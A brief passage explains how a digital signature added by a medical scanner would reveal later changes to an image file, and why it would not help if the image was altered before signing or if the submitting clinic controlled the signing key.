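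A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal any later change to a file, even one that the attack detector missed. It would not help if someone altered the image before the scanner signed it, or if the clinic submitting the scan controlled the signing key.
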